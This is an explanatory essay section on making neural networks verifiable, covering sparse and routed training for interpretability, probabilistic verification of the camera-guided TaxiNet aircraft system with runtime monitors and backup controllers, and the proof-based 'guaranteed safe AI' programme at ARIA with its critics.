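*Codebook Features* (2023) applies a milder constraint that works with an ordinary transformer. It replaces a component's activations with a combination of a few vectors from a fixed-length list, the codebook, which the network learns during training. The component's output can then take only a limited number of values, and a person can study the vectors one at a time.

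This resembles restoration. Suppose the list contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the network picks the nearest entry. An activation of (0.9, 0.2) becomes (1, 0), and it still does if interference shifts it to (0.8, 0.3), so the error disappears. An activation that starts exactly on one entry can move by up to half the distance to the other, about 0.71 here, before the choice changes.

Designers of logic gates make sure that a valid input never leaves the output close to the boundary between 0 and 1. Codebooks don't provide this guarantee. A transformer layer can produce (0.5, 0.5), which is equally close to the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the slightest error decides which one replaces it. The codebooks also act on the outputs of attention heads and MLPs before those outputs enter the residual stream, so they can't remove any interference that arises there between entries from different components.

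### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI constrained the connections instead. They trained language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number, typically over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

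Each neuron then uses only a few positions in the residual stream, so most pairs of neurons have no direct connection. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao considers this a straightforward way to be sure there are no interference weights, although he says it comes at a "terrible cost" in training.

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quote to match the opening one. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task with the rest of the model frozen at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the constraint) that predicted code equally well.

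The quote circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head finds the quote and copies its type to the end of the string. These main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so understanding everything they do would mean examining 32 more. They are unusually isolated for parts of a neural network, but not every circuit is so isolated. In a circuit that counts brackets, six channels have 283 connections.

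Reading the bracket circuit also revealed a fault. The model decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the earlier tokens. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would close too few brackets at the end of a long nested list. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

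They also tried something close to restoration, replacing each node's response in a circuit with a step function so that it could take only two values. This often worked, but some nodes needed more than two, such as one that has different values outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Keeping more nonzero weights generally made circuits easier to convert to two values but also made them larger, so restoration may conflict somewhat with having few connections.

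Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether short rules can describe when single weights are needed. They set a weight to zero, found the text where this mattered most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight is needed. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it under the rule leaves an increase of 0.002, the rule accounts for 80 percent of the effect. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75 percent, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25 percent. On new text, rules reliably passed for 15 and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense ones. Short rules therefore worked for a far larger share of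 the weights in the sparse models, but still not for most of them.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and nearly all the numbers in a sparse model are zero. A specialized chip could skip the zeros, but it would need extra area for the wiring that takes each remaining weight to the right place. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its ability and its readability. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as challenging.

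### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the model uses. A February 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones. It also ran the same kind of search on a nonsense task the model had never learned, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time, which shows that the search can create a behaviour by choosing what to delete, as well as find one the model already has.

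Circuits for real tasks had similar problems. In one model, an attention head attended to the name to choose between "he" and "she", but in the extracted circuit the same head attended equally to every word. In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search used only prompts in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits it found did this and failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right in 81 percent of those cases.

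The replication replaced the values of deleted nodes with zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with the nodes' average values. Using averages may be more faithful, but it gave circuits of about 100 nodes even for choosing a pronoun. The replication criticizes the search, not sparse training. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test and found that deleting only the circuit severely damages performance. This shows that the circuit matters, but not that it works the same way inside the full model as it does alone.

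The result of comparing circuits between networks can depend on the method of comparison. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares two transformers that predict the next step of a proof in Lean, one dense and one with 75 percent of its weights set to zero. Their top ten attention heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between equal scores, but much less when ties were broken at random. The overlap between groups of connections was sometimes close to chance. An equivalence checker couldn't use such circuits as cut points without first proving that they match.

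### Limiting the number of active neurons

Researchers can also keep all the weights and limit how many neurons are active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained small language models on children's stories. In its main model, only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each layer affect any one token.

To measure readability, they had another model describe a neuron from examples and then use the description to guess which new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 86.6 percent of the time for the sparse model and 60.5 percent for a dense model with the same loss, where random guessing would score 50 percent. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 66.7 percent, so most of the improvement came from the limit, not the extra neurons.

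The cost is easy to compare with the extra area of standard cells, because the dense model with the same loss had only an eighth as many neurons per layer. Across 35 models, the loss roughly followed

loss = 1.696 × *M*<sup>−0.038</sup> × *K*<sup>−0.015</sup>,

where *M* is the number of neurons in a layer divided by the width of the residual stream, and *K* is the number allowed to be active. Reducing *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, and a layer needs about 2.3 times as many neurons to make up for it.

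Korznikov and colleagues also trained a smaller dense layer to imitate one of these sparse layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. This is evidence that having too few neurons can cause superposition, contrary to Cammarata's reading of the image classifier, although the two studies used different models and methods.

### Routing a skill to chosen parts

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets researchers decide which parts of a network each kind of example can change, using a mask that blocks some of the usual adjustments to the weights.

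In their simplest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuild the pictures. The mask let the digits 0 to 4 shape only the first 16 numbers, and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. They then trained a separate decoder on just the last 16 numbers. It could rebuild the digits 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

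The separation was less clean in a language model with 700 million parameters. The researchers routed 20 words and word parts related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. To repair the damage, the researchers trained the model a little more on ordinary text. Even after they also retrained it on two of the hazardous texts, its loss was still 0.18 above the original level on that subject, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The knowledge was partly confined to the chosen neurons, but the model needed more training after they were removed.

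Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, dealt with this by also training the rest of the network to work alone. They set aside some neurons and attention heads for biology. Biology articles could change only those parts, and the program switched them off for articles known to be on other subjects. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model this way on Wikipedia and could then delete its biology parts without a repair step. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6 percent. Restoring the model's normal performance on biology took 92 million tokens of further training, as many as for a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. It took 13 million tokens when a standard method had been used to remove the knowledge from a finished model.

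Routing can also work when some labels are wrong. If a classifier misses a biology article, training on it can change any weight, but the biology parts already help predict it and tend to absorb most of the change. Less knowledge leaked into the other parts as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are small.

Two recent papers extend the idea. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable "experts", groups of neurons that a model uses for only some tokens. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to reinforcement learning. The method adds two small sets of weights to a model, trains only one of them on the unintended behaviour it detects, and later removes that set.

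In Shilov and colleagues' model, the rest of the network works without the biology parts, but the biology parts depend on the rest. This one-way isolation is enough for removing a subject, but not for checking what the biology parts do by themselves. The evidence also comes from deleting parts and measuring the loss. Such tests don't prove that no prompt could draw out the missing knowledge.

### Whether the price is worth paying

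| Constraint | What researchers showed | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learned logic gates (Kresse and colleagues) | Proofs of fairness and robustness for networks of up to about 900 gates | Little or no accuracy on small datasets |
| Few nonzero weights (Gao and colleagues) | More readable circuits, some of them fairly well isolated | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Few active neurons (Korznikov and colleagues) | More readable neurons | 8 times as many neurons per layer |
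| Routed training (Shilov and colleagues) | A subject that people can remove | 6 percent slower training |

These results mostly support the prediction that structural constraints make networks easier to check but worse at their tasks. Clune and colleagues' evolved networks, which performed better when connections were penalized, look like the exception. The loss in performance varies enormously, and none of these methods has produced a capable network whose parts are readable, isolated and proved correct.

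Constrained networks may lose to unconstrained ones, because a company that ignores the constraints can train a more capable model for the same money, and most customers will choose that model. Chipmakers, though, accepted a similar disadvantage when they adopted standard cells, which take up extra area.

Chip engineers had more reason than AI developers to accept design constraints. Standard cells saved them an enormous amount of labour. Training already sets a network's billions of weights automatically, so a constraint saves no work until someone tries to check the network. Mistakes in hardware are also harder to correct. Intel had to replace its faulty Pentium chips, but an AI developer can retrain a model or put a filter in front of it.

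The amount of overhead matters too. Chipmakers accepted larger chips, but not chips a hundred times larger. By that standard, a 6 percent slowdown seems acceptable. Eight times as many neurons might be too, since Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models already widen their layers 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in computation. Weight sparsity currently requires far too much computation for a leading model. Better software will probably help. The replication's code already trained sparse models about three times as fast as OpenAI's, but most of the gap remains.

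Gao and colleagues suggest partly avoiding this drawback by keeping the dense model and training a sparse one to explain it. At each layer, "bridges" translate the activations of one model into those of the other. In a test with the quote task, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. The sparse model then has the same role as a behavioural model of an analog circuit, so someone still has to check that it matches the dense model.

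## Verifying a system that contains a learned component

When engineers test a mixed-signal chip, they replace an analog block with a behavioural model. They can likewise replace a neural network inside a larger machine with a simple model. The model only has to list what the network may output in each situation, not explain how the network works. Engineers can then try to prove that the rest of the machine stays safe whichever of those outputs occurs.

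### Perception contracts

For a network that estimates a machine's state from camera pictures, researchers call such a model a perception contract. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the definition. Let *R* be a set of safe states, and let *M*(*x*) be the outputs that the contract allows when the true state is *x*. The contract has to meet two conditions:

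- Conformance: in every state *x* in *R* and every environment it covers, the network's output is in *M*(*x*).
- Correctness: if the state is in *R* and the controller acts on any output in *M*(*x*), the next state is also in *R*.

If both hold, a system that starts in *R* never leaves it.

Suppose a car has to stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. Its true offset is *x*, the network reports *x* + *e*, and at each step the controller moves the car back by half the reported offset. The next offset is

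*x* − ½(*x* + *e*) = ½*x* − ½*e*.

If the car is within 1 metre of the centre and the error *e* is at most 1 metre, the next offset is at most ½ + ½ = 1 metre. The car therefore stays in its lane with any network whose error never exceeds 1 metre, however large or opaque the network is.

Feedback also provides a kind of restoration here, because the effect of a single error halves at every later step. A steady error doesn't fade, though. If the network's position estimate is always 0.8 metres too far to the right, the car settles 0.8 metres to the left of the centre.

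The algebra proves only correctness. Conformance depends on the camera, the weather and the network together, so engineers usually test it on data. A single bad picture can cause an error of almost any size, so a realistic contract must often state how frequently each error occurs.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses an experimental system from Boeing that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, takes a picture and estimates the plane's distance from the line and its angle to it. A controller steers using those estimates, the plane moves, and the camera takes the next picture. The plane must never be more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

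Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They divided distances into five ranges and angles into three, then counted how often TaxiNet chose each range on 11,108 pictures. These are the results for the angle:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported negative angle | Reported positive angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
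| Negative angle | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Positive angle | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

With the table in place of the network, the system has a small number of states and a known probability of moving from each one to the next. When the plane is heading straight, the controller has a 30.4 percent chance of correcting a negative angle that doesn't exist. This correction may turn the plane to a real angle, and the table gives the chance that the network will detect it. The program PRISM adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in a forbidden state, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. It would take no longer for a network with a billion parameters, because the size of the table depends only on the number of possible outputs.

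The table averages over all the pictures, which hides a large difference between bright and dark ones. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, made a separate table for each kind of lighting. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of the bright pictures but only 53.87 percent of the dark ones. From each table, they calculated the probability that the plane strays too far from the line within 40 steps. The figures below are the worst case for a plane that has at least a 90 percent chance of starting centred and straight.

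| Lighting | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Mixed at random at every step | 30.7% |

An engineer who had tested TaxiNet only in bright light would have underestimated the risk in the dark by a factor of 18. The risk estimate from the mixed table is also misleading, at about ten times the risk in bright light and little more than half the risk in the dark.

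The errors in the dark probably do so much damage because they mostly go in one direction. When the plane was centred and straight in a dark picture, TaxiNet reported this correctly 499 times and reported a negative angle 621 times. When the plane was centred but had a positive angle, TaxiNet reported this correctly 84 times and reported "straight" 188 times. If the controller turns the plane to correct a negative angle that isn't there, the network will often miss the positive angle that results. This is like the steady error in the lane example, which feedback can't remove.

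Watson and colleagues also give a rule for when nobody knows in what order the lighting will change. If each stretch of taxiing has at most a probability ε of failure, whatever the lighting, then the probability of failure over *k* stretches is at most

1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup>.

For ε = 5 percent and ten stretches, this is about 40 percent. The rule requires an assumption about the plane's starting position that still holds at the end of each stretch. It covers the listed conditions in any order, but not unlisted conditions such as snow.

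### When the error rates change

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the pictures the network sees in use come from the same distribution as the test pictures. If the distributions differ, the calculation is still correct for the table, but the table no longer describes how the network behaves in use.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure how well a guarantee carries over to a new environment. They give each error rate a range instead of a single value, and prove a lower bound on the probability of safety that holds for all rates within those ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates fall within the original ranges. Suppose the range for one error is 2 to 6 percent. If the network makes that error 40 times in 1,000 new tests,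 the true rate is almost certainly within the range. If it makes the error 90 times, the true rate is almost certainly above the range. The resulting guarantee has two levels. With confidence 1 − γ, the new environment fits the model, and if it does, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that had to reach a target using noisy position estimates. In an unchanged environment, the confidence was between 65 and 78 percent. In ten environments with a constant offset added to the estimates, it was zero, and the agent's success rate fell from 100 percent to between 2.5 and 50.5 percent. The method therefore detects large changes. They left out smaller offsets because they couldn't establish whether those environments still fitted the model, and these may be the cases where an engineer most needs help. The reported confidence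 is also the median over the system's states, so up to half of the states could fit less well than it suggests.

A low bound on the probability of success can come from a coarse model rather than a dangerous system. The model here divides space into squares, and halving their width raised the bound from 3.6 to 99.98 percent.

### Runtime checks and backup controllers

An engineer can also add checks that run while the system is in use. In the taxiing study, a check tested for patterns of neuron activity previously associated with large errors. About 82 percent of the pictures passed, and the heading was right for 76 percent of those, compared with 70 percent of all pictures. When a picture fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after several failures in a row.

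The calculation treats each new picture as an independent attempt, which gives three failures in a row a probability of 0.6 percent. On a dark taxiway, whatever spoiled the first picture may well spoil the next two, so the probability of aborting could be much higher than calculated.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues derive the check from the safety property. Their program takes a model of the controller and the plane, without the network, and works backwards from the forbidden states to rule out every sequence of estimates that could lead to one. What remains is the weakest assumption that keeps the plane safe, meaning that a network is safe in this system if and only if it satisfies the assumption. They consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet does, so they propose monitoring its outputs instead.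 The monitor usually doesn't have access to the plane's true position. A version that uses only the estimates is stricter, so it may intervene when the plane is in no danger.

Miao and colleagues correct the estimates and leave the controller in place. For each output of the network, their method works out which true states could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. If a camera in fog reports a car 30 metres ahead, and the true distance could be anything from 18 to 35 metres, the controller brakes as if it were 18. The method kept the car safe in 33 of 45 simulated driving scenarios where the original system had become unsafe, and journeys took only 2.8 percent longer on average. They attribute the 12 failures to sets of possible states that left out the true one. They used a second neural network to estimate those sets from data, so the correction also depends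 on a learned component.

In the strongest arrangement, a monitor hands control to a simpler backup controller that engineers can verify fully. If it does this while the backup can still keep the system safe, the safety proof holds whatever the network does. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the road every half second, the car may travel another 10 metres first, so the handover has to happen at least 50 metres from a stationary obstacle.

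But the monitor still has to measure the distance. It needs a separate sensor with known error limits, because using the same camera network would make the proof depend on that network again. The backup also needs a safe action, such as stopping, which is possible for a taxiing plane but not for one in the air.

### Specifications for pedestrians and harmless answers

A system can have a specification even when the network inside it has none. The taxiing system's safety property concerns the plane's position, which people can measure, and each test picture was labelled with the true position, so nobody had to define what a centre line looks like to verify the system.

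For a self-driving car, "never hit a pedestrian" is also a short requirement, but a proof needs a model of where people might be and how they move. It also needs the network's error rates for people of every appearance, in every posture and kind of light. "Pedestrian" has no formal definition, so human labellers must decide whether a child in a cardboard box or a rider pushing a scooter counts, and the contract depends on their decisions.

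It is even harder to specify what counts as a harmless answer from a language model. Whether an answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, and no measurable limit defines harm the way 8 metres defines failure for the plane. A measured error rate also means little when users deliberately search for failures. Refusing to answer could serve as the backup, but the monitor that triggers a refusal would still need some definition of harm.

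People who write monitors for robots face a similar problem. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calls writing formal specifications over learned representations an open challenge. It proposes building rules from embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent what it observes. One such rule is that a gripper holding an object must not drop it before reaching the deposit box. The rule defines the order of events exactly, but a learned representation determines what counts as "holding", so someone has to test that part against examples.

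For some tasks, engineers can remove the opaque component. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a program that examines a trained network and writes Python code for the algorithm it learned. In a toy example, the researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set. The proof was possible because addition has an exact definition. Code extracted from a pedestrian detector might be easier to read than the network, but engineers still couldn't prove it correct, because there is no exact definition of a pedestrian to check it against.

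### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to very capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, the specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The taxiing study has all three on a small scale. Its world model is the table of errors together with the plane's dynamics, its specification is the limits on distance and angle, and its verifier is PRISM.

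Such a guarantee covers untested situations, as long as the world model includes them. It also doesn't require trust in the AI system that finds the proof. *Safeguarded AI* (Nora Ammann, 2026) describes certificates that may be hard to find but are much easier to check. In the lane example, the certificate is the statement that an offset of at most 1 metre always leads to another offset of at most 1 metre. An AI system could need a long search to find a similar certificate for a power grid with a neural controller.

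Ammann's document is the current plan for a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple started the programme in 2024 to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025, it cancelled an £18 million strand that was to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, so many of the abilities it needed would probably arrive anyway. The programme later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper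 has become less likely.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now mainly funds cybersecurity and tools for writing and checking proofs. According to its page in December 2026, eight new projects will receive £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

Proving things about software is much easier than proving things about a taxiway, because software's components are digital and engineers can often specify them exactly. But ARIA's stated reasons for the change were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so the change isn't evidence that guarantees about physical systems failed. Ammann still hopes to achieve such guarantees later, including by certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together, but the original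 idea remains mostly untested.

### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the world model is the weak point. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, a prover would need accurate models and data about the starting conditions, which would be very difficult to get. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that some proposals need knowledge of biology far beyond the state of the art. For example, researchers don't know what a large share of human RNA does.

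*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly anticipates this objection. The world model doesn't have to be complete, and where something is uncertain, it can allow more possibilities than really exist. TaxiNet's error table doesn't model optics, yet it supports a useful calculation. But a looser model makes the rest of the proof harder, as do looser assumptions about what passes between a network's layers. If the lane contract allowed errors of any size, nobody could prove that the car stays in its lane. Researchers probably have to determine separately for each application whether a suitable model exists.

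People may not have to write the models by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents should learn models of their surroundings in a form that tools can analyse, with measurable errors. The learned model would still need checking against reality, as TaxiNet did. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate prediction alone doesn't show that a world model is safe to use, because errors elsewhere in the system can still lead to unsafe decisions.

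In a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who supports proof-based safety, agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but draws different conclusions. He accepts that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles, but he expects adversaries to become much more powerful over the next decade and AI systems to become much better at mathematics. For self-driving cars, he wants manufacturers to supply machine-checkable certificates that also cover threats such as someone taking control of many vehicles to block roads.

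He was right about the mathematics, as the Lean proofs of October 2026 show. That progress makes verification easier and may help with writing models, but it doesn't provide the measurements that Dickson says are missing. A better prover can't calculate how often TaxiNet fails in the dark from the bright pictures. Rowhammer exposed the same kind of gap between a model of memory and real memory.

The specification may be an even harder problem than the world model. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Her programme therefore also funds work to help people write and audit specifications, and to decide whose view of acceptable risk those specifications should reflect.

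Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks developers who offered only verified software instead of generally capable AI couldn't compete. Tegmark would address this competitive problem by making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as the law forbids selling a drug without them. Such a law would remove the advantage of skipping the proof, but regulators would still have to decide which world model and specification to accept.
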